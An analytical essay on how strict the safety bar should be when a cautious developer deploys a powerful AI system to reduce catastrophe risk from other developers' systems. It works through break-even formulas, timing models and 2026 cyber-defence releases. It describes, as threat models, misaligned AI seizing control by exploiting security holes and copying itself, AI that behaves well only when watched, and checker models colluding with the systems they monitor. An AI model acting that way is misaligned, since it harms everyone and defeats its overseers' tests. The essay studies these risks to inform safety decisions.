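# Setting the safety bar for a defensive AI deployment by comparing its risk with the risk from other developers

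## The choice a cautious developer faces

A defensive deployment is the use of a powerful AI system to lower the risk that other developers' systems cause a catastrophe. AI safety researchers worry that an advanced system could be misaligned, meaning that it has goals its makers never intended, and that a capable enough system could end human control over the world in pursuing those goals. A developer that shares this worry but thinks its own system is safe has a reason to use it before less careful developers finish theirs. It also has a reason to hold back, since it can't prove the system is safe and a mistake would harm everyone. The open questions are how small the chance of a mistake has to be, and whether the answer should depend on how dangerous the other developers are.

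In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked through the problem with an imaginary company called Magma, a name he took from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI (roughly, AI that can automate everything people do to advance science and technology) within a year. It can also take extra precautions for somewhere between six months and two years without much chance that anyone else deploys a comparable system first, either because it is well ahead or because its closest competitors are about as careful as it is.

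Karnofsky acknowledged that his scenario favors Magma. He assumed that the company is a good actor in its effects as well as its intentions, and he assumed the same of its partner, a hypothetical international agency that tracks AI projects and acts against dangerous ones. A real company can't simply assume this about itself. He also expected any scenario of this kind to look silly in some ways in hindsight. The scenario is useful because it isolates a decision that more detail would obscure. Magma is the deployer, the developer that has to choose, and its rivals are all the other developers whose systems might cause a catastrophe, including those that don't compete with it for customers.

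### Action risk and inaction risk

If Magma goes ahead, its system may be misaligned and take control of the world's resources from people. Karnofsky called this action risk. He thought free access to the internet might be enough for a capable system to do this, because it could exploit security holes, copy itself many times and persuade people to help it. If Magma instead decides not to build such a dangerous system, it faces inaction risk, because it should expect somebody else to build one, quite possibly with less care.

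The own-failure probability, *f*, is the chance that the deployer's own system causes a catastrophe if the deployer goes ahead. The rival risk, *r*, is the chance that some rival's system causes one if the deployer holds back.

Karnofsky compared the situation to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could endanger all the racers. He also noted that the companies partly create the race themselves, because each would like to go slowly but fears that another will get there first and take less care. So some of the inaction risk Magma sees from its rivals may exist because they are hurrying in response to Magma.

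A trusted system could find better ways of keeping AI systems aligned, which Magma could share so that its rivals' systems become less dangerous too. It could find and patch the security holes that a misaligned system would otherwise exploit. It could also search Magma's data for signs that a misaligned system is active somewhere, and help to obstruct it. It could help governments watch for dangerous projects, enforce agreements about them and, in the most extreme use on Karnofsky's list, develop surveillance or military technology to stop them. If safe systems were widely used, a misaligned system would also have more trouble making money or gaining allies, because the economy would already be full of similarly capable safe ones.

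These uses require very different amounts of trust. Writing software patches requires relatively little, because engineers can check a patch before they install it, and releasing cyber-capable models to defenders requires not much more. A system that designs weapons for a government, or is deployed throughout the economy, has far more opportunity to do harm. The own-failure probability therefore depends on the use as well as the system, and a developer that quotes one figure for "the model" leaves out the use.

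The benefit is uncertain as well. Let *s* be the remaining rival risk, which is the chance that a rival's system causes a catastrophe, given that the deployer has deployed and its own system has not failed. A defensive deployment's protection is the gap between *r* and *s*, and Karnofsky gave several reasons why that gap might be small. Attack might be so much easier than defence that dangerous systems do catastrophic damage even when safe ones have several times the resources. Rivals might invest more and pull ahead. Magma's alignment methods might also stop working as its systems grow stronger, and it would then lose the lead that the plan depends on.

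### Why a system that passes every test can still fail

In Karnofsky's ordinary case for defensive deployment, a cautious developer waits until it is confident that its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, then deploys it urgently. He defined success as a system advanced enough to help a great deal and "very unlikely" to cause a global catastrophe through misalignment. He declined to put a number on "very unlikely" because he thought people disagreed too widely about both the default odds and what would count as good enough. He did say that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in his scenario below 10% or above 90%.

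More testing would help, but it can't bring the figure down to zero. Suppose a system does something dangerous in a test, and the developer penalises it in training until it stops. The system may have learned not to do dangerous things, or only not to do them where its supervisors could notice, and its test record would be clean in either case. The behaviour that matters most is what the system would do with a real opportunity to take power, and the developer can't safely stage that situation. Karnofsky named this the King Lear problem, after the king who learned how his daughters would treat him only once he had given them his kingdom.

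Developers can reduce their uncertainty about whether a system is safe. They can search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour, try to read the system's internal state, have AI systems check one another, or spend a hundred times the usual effort examining work that already looks fine. Karnofsky recommended all of these but had reservations about each (for example, AI systems might collude with the ones they check). He disliked talk of "solving" alignment for much the same reason. In his view, a developer makes catastrophe as unlikely as it can for a specific system in a specific setting, then faces the problem again with the next system. A developer that calls a system "verified safe" can mean only that the system has passed every check the developer knew how to run.

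The choice is harder when the developer isn't confident and is running out of time, because others are about to deploy dangerous systems and the milder measures won't stop them. Karnofsky first looked to governments, which might suppress the dangerous projects with the help of AI systems that are highly likely to be safe. Beyond that, he could imagine that Magma should accept a real risk of deploying a catastrophically misaligned system rather than stand by while others deployed theirs, though he thought this should be "a true last resort".

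He accepted the logic of the comparison, writing that in theory a developer should deploy if the risks of not doing so are greater than the risks of doing so. But he doubted the judgment of whoever makes the comparison, because the inputs are hard to assess and any given actor may be biased towards thinking that the world is better off if it acts first. He wanted a high bar to correct for that bias. He didn't say how high, and the height can't be worked out from his argument. His argument also implies that an assessor without the bias would need a smaller margin, so it matters a good deal who does the assessing.

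### Weighing one risk against another

Doctors and regulators have long faced decisions like this one. *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995), a book of case studies from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, supplied the standard terms. The target risk is the danger a measure is meant to reduce, and a countervailing risk is a danger the measure creates or increases. For Magma, the target risk is a catastrophe from a rival's system, and the countervailing risk is a catastrophe from its own.

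Whether a low daily dose of aspirin is worth its risks depends on how much danger the patient is already in. The James Lind Library's *Expected advantages should outweigh expected disadvantages* compares two groups for whom the drug has the same side effect. Among people who have already had a heart attack or a stroke, aspirin prevents enough deaths, heart attacks and strokes to clearly outweigh the serious stomach and bowel bleeding it causes. Among people over 50 with no symptoms of heart disease, the heart attacks prevented and the bleeds caused are closely balanced, and reasonable patients choose differently. Similarly, a chance of failure in a developer's own deployment that looks tolerable when the risk from other developers is 40% may be indefensible when that risk is 3%.

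Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, turned this into a rule for regulators. They should look for the largest difference between the risk they remove and the risk they add, rather than refuse all side effects or ignore them. His examples include the US government's figures on airbags, as of 1997. Airbags on the driver's side had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers. On the passenger's side they had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. A regulator who refused to cause any death would have given up the 164 lives that passenger airbags saved, while one who counted only the lives saved would have overlooked the children killed.

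Putting children in the back seat and introducing airbags that adjust to the occupant was a better answer than either. *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (Wiener, 2020) uses this solution to illustrate a risk-superior move, Graham and Wiener's term for an option that lowers several risks together. Magma's months of delay are valuable for the same reason. If Magma spends them making its system safer, and its rivals don't deploy in the meantime, it can lower its own probability of failure without raising the risk from rivals.

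Critics of this school think that such options are common. *The precautionary principle and risk‐risk tradeoffs* (2008) reviewed many supposed trade-offs in health and environmental policy and found that only a few were real. In many of the supposed cases, a safer alternative had been available at the time, and in some the countervailing risk never materialised. The finding concerns pesticides and food additives, so it applies to AI only as a warning. Still, any developer that presents its choice as "us or them" should first show that these are the only options.

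Magma's comparison is easier than most in one way, because it doesn't require weighing different kinds of harm, such as cancers and car crashes, against each other. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's 1996 review of the book, sets out its classification of trade-offs, which depends on whether the new risk is of the same type as the old one and falls on the same people. The passenger airbag moved a risk of death in a crash from adults to children, which Graham and Wiener would call a risk transfer. A defensive deployment is closer to what they called a risk offset, where the new risk cancels part of the reduction in the old one. An AI catastrophe threatens everybody no matter whose system causes it, so if the two possible catastrophes are about equally bad, the deployer can compare their probabilities directly.

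The developer's choice is much harder in another way. Researchers learned what aspirin does by giving it to some patients and withholding it from others, and the airbag figures came from counting deaths on the road. Wiener was enthusiastic about learning from experience, but he made an exception for risks that could end civilisation, because they are too rare for regulators to learn from and too destructive to wait for. He wanted precautions in advance, and added that somebody must still weigh the catastrophes those precautions might cause.

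The usual mistakes in such weighing may not bias an AI company in the same direction as a regulator. Esty reported three explanations from Graham and Wiener for regulators' mistakes: officials overlook side effects outside their remit, especially when these fall on people with no voice in the decision; they give more weight to recent and visible dangers than to slow ones; and the law often narrows what an agency may consider. An AI company has no such remit, but almost everyone who would suffer from its mistake has no say in its decision. A rival's launch date is also much more vivid than an undiscovered flaw in the company's own system. Both factors would push the company towards deploying, which is the bias Karnofsky feared.

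### Three claims that sound alike

A developer justifying a deployment may claim that its system is safer than its rivals' systems, that deploying it adds little risk, or that deploying it lowers the total risk. These claims are easy to confuse, but only the last describes a defensive deployment that works. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much the claims differ. It assumes that the developers' failures are independent, which may not be true in practice.

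Suppose a deployer's system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, while the rival risk is 20%. If the rivals carry on as before, deploying this safer system raises the total risk from 20% to 24%, because the chance of avoiding both catastrophes is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%. Being safer than a rival is enough only if the deployer's system runs instead of the rival's.

"Our deployment adds little risk" is a claim about marginal risk, which is the change in risk a system causes relative to a stated baseline. The same system may add almost no risk if a dozen similar ones are already running, but a lot if there are none. Even when the claim is true, it doesn't show that the deployment protects anyone. If the own-failure probability is 0.5% and the rivals again carry on as before, the total risk rises from 20% to 20.4%. That increase might be acceptable in exchange for some other benefit, such as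 medical research, but the developer would then have to argue for the benefit. The deployment may also have indirect effects. Karnofsky warned that news of what the latest systems can do might spur incautious developers to race harder, in which case the remaining rival risk would be higher than the rival risk was before.

Suppose the rival risk is 40%, and a deployment with a 5% chance of own-failure would cut it to 10%. The total would fall from 40% to 14.5%, so "our deployment lowers total risk" is true, although a 5% chance of catastrophe should not be called "little risk". The claim about total risk can be true even if the system is less safe than any rival's. Five rivals with a 10% chance of disaster each make for a rival risk of about 41%. A deployer whose own system has a 15% chance of disaster, but could bring the rivals' combined risk down to 5%, would cut the total to about 19%.

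In each of these examples, the answer depends on how much the deployment changes what happens to the rivals' systems. The break-even probability is the own-failure probability at which deploying leaves total risk unchanged, and it follows from *r* and *s* by simple algebra. A developer that offers evidence only about its own system has not yet provided any evidence about *r* or *s*.

### Absolute and comparative bars

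A developer, or a government acting for the public, can set a rule for deployment in two ways. An absolute bar limits own-failure probability regardless of what rivals do. For example, it might forbid deployment above one chance in a thousand, even if someone else is about to launch. A comparative bar sets the limit relative to the risk from rivals. Karnofsky's statement of what a developer should do in theory is a comparative bar with no margin, and his last resort is a comparative bar with a large margin.

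An absolute safety bar can increase total risk when the alternative to deploying is very bad. Suppose the bar allows at most a 1% chance of failure, and the cautious developer's system has a 2% chance but would reduce the risk from other developers from 40% to 5%. The bar would forbid deployment, leaving the total risk at 40% instead of about 7%.

A comparative bar avoids that result, but it becomes looser as rivals become more dangerous, or as the deployer comes to believe they have. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) raises a similar objection about military AI. It argues that the evaluation of AI models for national-security use is heading for a race to the bottom, and that these models should meet the established risk thresholds for other safety-critical and defence systems. Some AI companies have written clauses about competitors into their safety rules.

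If two companies use the same comparative bar and each believes that the other is the reckless one, each can find that its own deployment clears the bar. Each launch then adds to the risk that the other company cites as its reason for going ahead.

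## When deploying lowers the total risk

If the deployer withholds its system, the chance of a catastrophe is *r*, the rival risk. If it deploys, a catastrophe can happen in two ways. Its own system may fail, with probability *f*. Alternatively, its system may work, with probability 1 − *f*, but a rival's system may still cause a catastrophe, with probability *s*. The total risk with deployment is therefore *f* + (1 − *f*)*s*.

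Deploying lowers the total if this sum is smaller than *r*. Subtracting *s* from both sides gives *f*(1 − *s*) < *r* − *s*, and dividing by 1 − *s* gives the condition:

*f* < (*r* − *s*)/(1 − *s*)

The expression on the right is the break-even probability. Its numerator is the amount by which the deployment cuts the risk from rivals. The denominator raises the limit slightly, because a failure increases the risk of catastrophe from *s* to 1, which adds only 1 − *s*.

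Suppose the rival risk is 20%, the deployment would lower it to 15%, and the own-failure probability is 4%. (These numbers, like those in the examples below, are illustrative.) The total risk with deployment is 4% plus 96% of 15%, or 18.4%, so deploying helps a little. The break-even own-failure probability is 5.9%. A developer that compared its 4% directly with its rivals' 20% would think it had a wide margin, and might deploy even if its own-failure probability were 15%, which would raise the total risk to almost 28%.

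The result depends heavily on *s*, as the table shows for the same rival risk of 20%.

| Remaining rival risk (*s*) | Total risk if *f* is 4% | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.8% | 15.8% |
| 15% | 18.4% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 23.2% | 0% |
| 25% | 28.0% | none |

If deploying leaves the risk from rivals at 20%, any chance that the deployer's system fails adds to the total risk, even if that system is much safer than theirs. The total risk rises even with a perfectly safe system if deploying raises the risk from rivals to 25%.

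The break-even probability equals the full rival risk only if *s* is zero, which means that deploying keeps every rival's system from doing harm. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay written in a personal capacity while he worked at the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. The chance of human extinction is 50% if the first country builds it and the second doesn't, and 60% if the second country gets there first. A country that is sure its opponent will rush therefore has a strong argument for rushing too, despite the 50% risk of extinction. But if neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%, so rushing against a patient opponent adds 40 percentage points. The first country's system is equally dangerous in both cases, and only the rival risk differs.

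### How a deployment could make rivals less dangerous

A deployment can limit the damage a rival's system could do. Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, called this hardening the world. He thought AI systems could patch security holes and might in principle radically change the general level of cybersecurity by mathematically proving that enough of the world's code is secure. They could also speed up work on cheap diagnostic tests and vaccines, in case a rogue system tried to use a biological weapon. But he doubted that crowding misaligned systems out of the economy was the best use of safety effort.

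Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, wrote that hardening requires the safe systems, together with the people and resources behind them, to be at least as powerful in total as the less safe systems that others might deploy. This threshold keeps rising because rivals keep improving. He expected hardening to reduce the risk temporarily, giving the deployer time to build stronger safe systems for the next round.

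Protection is worth much less if it is temporary. Suppose the 20% rival risk is spread evenly over four years, and the deployment halves it in the first year but has no effect afterwards. The remaining rival risk is then 17.5%, and the break-even probability is about 3%. It would be about 11% if the deployment halved the risk in all four years. So the deployer has to measure *r* and *s* over the same period, and that period has to extend well past the likely end of the deployer's lead.

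Sharing better alignment methods with rivals could have a more lasting effect, and the same methods would lower *f* for the deployer's next system. Karnofsky thought that a big enough success with such methods could effectively eliminate action risk and substantially reduce inaction risk. But rivals have to adopt the methods, and those that add most to the danger may be the least interested.

The largest reduction would come from stopping rivals from running dangerous systems at all. AI systems might help design chips whose use outsiders can monitor, or inspections that don't expose trade secrets, and a government might use offensive cyber tools to shut a project down. Such enforcement gives the deployer's system much more power than patching does, so *f* probably rises as *s* falls. A developer can't combine a patching tool's low chance of failure with an enforcement system's strong protection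 in one calculation.

### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Hardening works only if defenders can keep up with attackers who also have AI. The best evidence comes from cybersecurity, particularly Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model for finding flaws in software. According to the Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, the project found more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026.

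In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared firms that had the access with Chinese and Russian technology firms that didn't. Relative to that group, firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they disclosed about 150% more high-impact ones. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, mainly because a smaller share were already being exploited when they were disclosed.

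This is good evidence that the release didn't backfire on the firms that took part, but weaker evidence that it protected them. Mosk found no change in the number of flaws that attackers exploited, so the share of flaws exploited fell only because firms disclosed more of them. Some of the extra flaws might have led to attacks later if nobody had fixed them, but a few months of data can't show how many.

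Figures for software as a whole are less comforting. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) summarises data from Google's threat researchers, who recorded 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, against 127 in the whole of 2025. The monthly rate therefore rose by about two thirds. One of the 141 was a flaw in remote-access software that an AI research agent had discovered, and a group of attackers was using it within four days of its disclosure. Monthly disclosures doubled over the same eight months, and the researchers saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed that year. For estimating *s*, the number of successful attacks and the damage they do matter more than this low percentage, which the Times Leader editorial took as a sign that defenders have at least a temporary advantage.

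Publishing a patch can help attackers, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the software to locate the flaw, then attack machines whose owners haven't installed the update. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* describes a system, discovered by Google, that did this around the clock. It compared versions of popular website software, wrote an attack and launched it at sites still running the old code, all without a human's approval. Many organisations take 30 to 60 days to fix critical flaws, according to the Times Leader editorial. If defenders find flaws faster than these organisations can install the patches, the organisations may end up more exposed than before.

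*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that under-resourced organisations with old computer systems face attackers strengthened by AI but can't adopt AI defences. It adds that defenders in some countries may lack access to the best models because of price, infrastructure or another state's export decision. The firms with early access in Mosk's study were large and American. A misaligned system seeking money or computing power could attack somebody else, so protecting the best-defended companies might do little to reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

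There are also general reasons to expect attackers to gain more than defenders. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that they will, and its explanation is that defensive tools search for flaws in advance but struggle to predict how an attack will unfold. It proposes that defenders build agents that can attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open which side will gain more, and says this depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and deployment standards. For example, operators of critical services need to know that a tool is reliable before they adopt it, and there is no standard method of assuring them, while attackers can use tools that often fail.

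Giving defenders early access looks worthwhile on this evidence, but it doesn't support a large gap between *r* and *s* for the catastrophes at issue here. The attackers in these figures are mostly criminals and spies, some using AI, and none is a misaligned system capable of taking over the world. Software is also relatively easy to defend, because a company can distribute a patch in hours, while a new vaccine takes months.

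### How a deployment could make rivals more dangerous

A defensive deployment backfires most directly if somebody steals the system. A thief with a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run copies of it. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* points out that attackers who run a model on their own machines can break its protections. Suppose the deployment in the main example lowers the rival risk to 15% if nobody steals the system, but there is a 10% chance of theft, which would raise the rival risk to 60%. The remaining rival risk is then 19.5%, and the break-even probability drops from 5.9% to 0.6%.

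*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) recommended strong security around model weights so that reckless actors can't steal and deploy unsafe systems. A thief can also steal a system that its developer has built but not deployed, so the only theft risk that counts against deploying is the extra risk that deployment adds. That extra risk is probably small if the developer keeps the model on its own servers, and larger if it sends copies to partners or governments.

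Rivals can learn from a deployment without stealing anything. A public demonstration shows them which capabilities are achievable, and published safety work may contain ideas for making systems more capable. Guest and colleagues described a relative progress problem, in which an alignment project can increase large-scale risk if it advances capabilities more than safeguards. They suggested that researchers consider sharing some findings only with groups that work on reducing risks from AI.

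A method that improves only safety can still increase risk. Suppose a rival's system would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if launched, and the rival has noticed enough problems that it won't launch. If a shared method cuts that chance to 10% and the rival then launches, the risk from that rival rises from zero to 10%. Guest and colleagues described this as a dangerous valley, in which a system is safe enough that its developer wants to deploy it but not safe enough for the deployment to benefit society. *Notes on risk compensation* examines the related case of a lab that responds to safety improvements by taking more risk, which can offset some, all or more than all of the safety gain.

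Halving the failure rate of a rival's current system may not halve the risk from that rival, because it may then build or launch something it would otherwise have held back. This doesn't mean that sharing safety methods usually does harm. Guest and colleagues were confident that alignment work could be very beneficial overall if its supporters dealt with such problems.

A visible lead may also alarm rivals. Some will spend less time on testing so they can catch up, an effect studied in formal models of AI races. Governments could react more violently. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) warned that hostile states may become more likely to take extreme preventive action against the United States if they see American AI development as a severe enough threat, whether or not AI could actually shift the balance of power that much. They proposed that the United States try to show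 that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival.

The deployer has to count the risk of a military attack on its country separately, because *r* and *s* cover only catastrophes caused by a rival's AI system. This risk matters most for the uses that could lower *s* the most, since other countries would fear a system meant to shut down their AI projects.

### When both systems could fail for the same reason

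Developers train their systems in similar ways, so a training method that tends to produce misaligned systems will probably do so at several companies. Part of the deployer's uncertainty about its own system is therefore uncertainty about how hard alignment is for all developers.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that we are in an easy world, where the deployer's own-failure probability is 1% and the rival risk is 5%, and a 30% chance that we are in a hard world, where they are 40% and 60%. Without deployment, the total risk is 70% of 5% plus 30% of 60%, or 21.5%. The table compares this with the total risk under two possible effects of deploying.

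| | No deployment | Deployment halves rival risk in both worlds | Deployment halves rival risk in the easy world only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk in the easy world | 5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Total risk in the hard world | 60% | 58% | 76% |
| Overall | 21.5% | 19.8% | 25.2% |

The developer's own probability of failure averages 12.7% over the two worlds, and halving the average rival risk brings that risk to about 10.8%. If the developer combined these averages as though the failures were independent, it would get a total of 22.1% and wrongly conclude that deploying raises the total risk even when the protection works in both worlds. The correct total is 19.8%, which is lower because the deployer fails mostly in the hard world, where a rival would probably have caused a catastrophe anyway.

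Carlsmith made a similar point about races. When one side rushes, it may add to the risk from the other side's rushing, for instance because alignment failures on the two sides aren't fully correlated. If they were, a second dangerous system would add no further chance of catastrophe. So a shared cause of failure can, up to a point, strengthen the case for deploying.

But a shared cause can also stop the protection from working. In the hard world, the alignment methods that the deployer passes on may not work, and its monitoring tools may miss the behaviour they are meant to catch. To break even in this example, the deployment has to cut the rival risk in the hard world from 60% to about 39%. Success in the easy world can't make up for failing to do that. If the deployment removed all of the rival risk in the easy world but had no effect in the hard one, the total would still be 23.5%.

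This limits what a developer can conclude from a good defensive record. Fixing ordinary software flaws shows that the tools work on problems people already understand, and a developer would expect much the same record in either world. If the developer could find out which world it was in and deploy only in the easy one, the total risk would fall to 20.4%. This is one reason a delay spent learning more can be valuable.

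### Unequal catastrophes and several rivals

The break-even formula treats the deployer's catastrophe and a rival's as equally bad. If the deployer's would be *k* times as bad, the limit on *f* becomes (*r* − *s*)/(*k* − *s*). In the main example, where the deployment lowers the rival risk from 20% to 15%, the limit falls from 5.9% to 2.7% if the deployer's catastrophe would be twice as bad, and to 0.05%, or one in 2,000, if it would be a hundred times as bad. A developer would be in roughly that last position if it used a system capable of ending human control over the world to prevent cyberattacks that were disastrous but survivable.

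The deployer's failure may also be less severe than a rival's catastrophe. If the failure is survivable, a rival can still cause a catastrophe afterwards, so the formula needs another term for that risk. Suppose the failure would be half as bad as a rival's catastrophe, and the developer would respond by shutting its system down, which would return the rival risk to 20%. The limit on the deployer's risk of failure would then be about 9%.

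A developer might be tempted to count a rival's success as a loss too. In Carlsmith's example, each country may also prefer a world order led by itself to one led by its opponent. Such a preference may be reasonable, but it strengthens the case for going first without reducing the risks of catastrophe, so a developer that includes it is no longer comparing only those risks.

When there are many rivals, the break-even probability depends on how many of them the deployment affects. If ten rivals each have an independent 2.2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the rival risk is about 20%. If the deployment stops only one of them, the break-even probability is 2.2%, the same as the risk from that rival. The risk from the other nine doesn't raise the break-even probability, however large it is. If the deployment instead halves the risk from each of the ten, the break-even probability is 10.6%.

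Several cautious developers may each be planning a defensive deployment, and each counts as a rival to the others. In the main example, one deployment with a 4% chance of failure lowered the total risk from 20% to 18.4%. Suppose a second developer, also with a 4% chance of failure, then deploys a similar system. The first has already fixed many of the flaws the second would have found, so the second lowers the risk from the reckless developers only from 15% to 14%. If the failures are independent, the total rises to 20.7%, which is worse than if neither had deployed. The second developer can avoid raising the total by measuring the rival risk after the first deployment. Two developers that decide at the same time can't do that unless they talk to each other.

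## Waiting, narrower uses and agreements with rivals

The break-even probability compares deploying now with never deploying, but a developer usually has other options. It can wait and make its system safer, use the system for something less dangerous, or try to change what its rivals do. Deploying now may be better than never deploying and still be worse than one of these.

### How long to wait

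Suppose safety work cuts the own-failure probability by a steady fraction λ of its current value each month. Meanwhile there is a constant chance *h* each month that a rival causes a catastrophe, and deploying ends that danger. Waiting another month lowers the own-failure probability by about λ*f*. It also exposes the world to the rivals for another month. That costs *h*(1 − *f*) rather than *h*, because in a share *f* of cases the deployer's own system would have caused a catastrophe anyway. Waiting is worthwhile while λ*f* is larger than *h*(1 − *f*), so the best moment to deploy comes when the two are equal:

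*f* = *h*/(λ + *h*)

(The chance of avoiding both catastrophes after a wait of *t* months is e^(−*ht*)(1 − *f*), and maximising it gives the same answer.)

With *h* at 1% a month, the developer should deploy once *f* falls to 9.1% if λ is 10% a month, or to 3.2% if λ is 30%. The table also gives the waiting time and total risk for a system that starts with a 30% chance of failure. All figures are illustrative.

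| Monthly fall in own-failure probability (λ) | Deploy when *f* reaches | Wait | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | none | 30% |
| 3% | 25% | 6 months | 29.4% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 12 months | 19.3% |
| 30% | 3.2% | 7 months | 10.2% |

When λ is 10%, the break-even formula can approve deploying immediately even though waiting would be safer. If rivals pose a risk of 1% a month, their total risk over five years is about 45%. Deploying would remove all of it, so the break-even probability is also 45%, and the formula would allow a system with a 30% chance of failure to be deployed on the first day. Yet waiting a year would cut the total risk from 30% to 19%.

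In the table, the longest wait occurs when safety progress is at an intermediate rate. A developer making fast progress soon finishes the work, while one making very slow progress gains too little each month to justify the exposure to rivals. As a result, a developer making no progress on safety gets the loosest bar. It could justify deploying by claiming that it can't make the AI any safer, and outsiders would find that claim hard to check.

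### What the timing formula assumes

Deploying probably won't end the danger from rivals. If it only halves their monthly hazard, the formula should use only the half it removes, and with λ at 10% the bar falls from 9.1% to 4.8%. A system that barely slows a reckless rival would have to be almost perfectly safe for deploying it to be better than waiting another month.

The hazard also changes over time. During a lead like the one Karnofsky gave Magma, *h* is close to zero and waiting adds almost no risk. Once the rivals catch up and *h* reaches, say, 5% a month, the bar with λ at 10% rises to 33%. Under this model, a leader should therefore spend most of its lead on safety, but how well that works depends on how accurately it estimates when the lead will end.

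The rate λ is the most doubtful quantity. In the formula, safety work can push *f* towards zero, but some flaws may be impossible to find with available methods. If such flaws account for 5 percentage points of the risk, progress slows as the developer nears that floor, and the best moment comes earlier, at 13.6%. The developer also sees only test results, not *f* itself, so training that taught a system to behave only when watched would look just like rapid progress on safety.

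Delaying deployment also carries some risk that the developer's own system will fail, because the developer has to run the system to study it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that nobody had deployed broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation.

The same formula applies to threats other than rivals. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes an earlier, minimalist model that weighs the accumulating background risk to humanity against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. In that model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. This is the condition derived above, if "improvement" means growth in the chance of success, 1 − *f*. If the developer's own probability of failure falls by 10% a year, the bar is about 1% with a background hazard of 0.1% a year, and about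 9% with a hazard of 1% a year. A government that counted its own defeat by another state as part of the hazard would therefore launch earlier than was best for everybody else.

Bostrom's own model counts the remaining years of life of people who are alive today. It assumes that one person in 40 dies each year before superintelligence, and one in 1,400 after a successful launch. By his formula, the best time to launch is when the risk of catastrophe has dropped to 18.6% if that risk falls by 10% a year, or to 3.4% if it halves every year. A developer can't use these bars for a defensive deployment, although they look similar to the ones for rivals. They depend mostly on deaths from ageing and disease, whereas a defensive deployment is meant only to prevent catastrophes from other AI systems. Bostrom also left the interests of future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom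 took Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

Bostrom's account of how safety work might progress is more useful here. He expects moderate progress before the system exists, because researchers have to study weaker precursors. Once they have the real system, he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of slower but still fast progress, until the easier problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause once the system exists, for months or a small number of years, before full deployment. Magma's delay would fall in this period of fast progress. Nobody has measured these rates, though, and rapid progress on visible faults might leave the hidden ones unfixed.

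Bostrom also gave a reason not to fix the launch date in advance. In one of his models, the developer doesn't know whether its system starts with a 1% chance of catastrophe, a 99% chance or one of five values in between. The developer runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing equals its current risk. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. Such tests can identify a terrible system, but he noted that they usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. A developer trying to deploy at exactly 9.1% would need much better tests.

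### Using less of the system

Graham and Wiener, whose work on trade-offs between risks supplied the airbag example, pictured such choices as a frontier. Wiener explains that they adapted it from the curve economists draw to show the combinations of goods a society can produce. Each point on the risk frontier is a combination of protection against two risks that society can achieve with its current means. Weakening airbags moves society along the frontier, because weaker airbags kill fewer children but also save fewer adults. A risk-superior move, such as the airbag that adjusts to its occupant, pushes the frontier outwards.

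Using a lead to make a system safer also pushes outwards the frontier between the system's own probability of failure and the protection it gives against rivals. Restricting what the system does usually moves the developer along that frontier, reducing both the probability of failure and the protection. The total risk may still be lower.

The deployment in the previous section had a 4% chance of failure and cut the rival risk from 20% to 15%, for a total risk of 18.4%. Suppose the developer could instead give vetted defenders a tool that only finds and patches software flaws. If the tool has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe and cuts the rival risk to 17%, the total risk is 17.2%, so the narrower use is better even though it reduces the rival risk by less.

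The narrower use also changes the test for the full deployment. The full deployment's own-failure probability is 4%, which is below the 5.9% at which it breaks even with doing nothing but above the 2.5% at which it breaks even with the patching tool. A developer that leaves the patching tool out of its comparison would therefore approve a deployment that it should reject.

### The defender-first releases of 2026

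Developers have already tried a version of this with AI models that are good at hacking. On 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was giving Claude Mythos Preview to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. It justified the early access by predicting that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to actors with no commitment to deploying them safely.

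Anthropic was more specific in June. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. It was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet its security requirements first. It also admitted that a general release would need much stronger safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

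This is close to the reasoning behind a defensive deployment, which explicitly includes rivals' upcoming systems. But Anthropic's main worry was that people would misuse those systems. The argument for helping defenders patch software before attackers get a similar model doesn't depend on rivals' models being misaligned.

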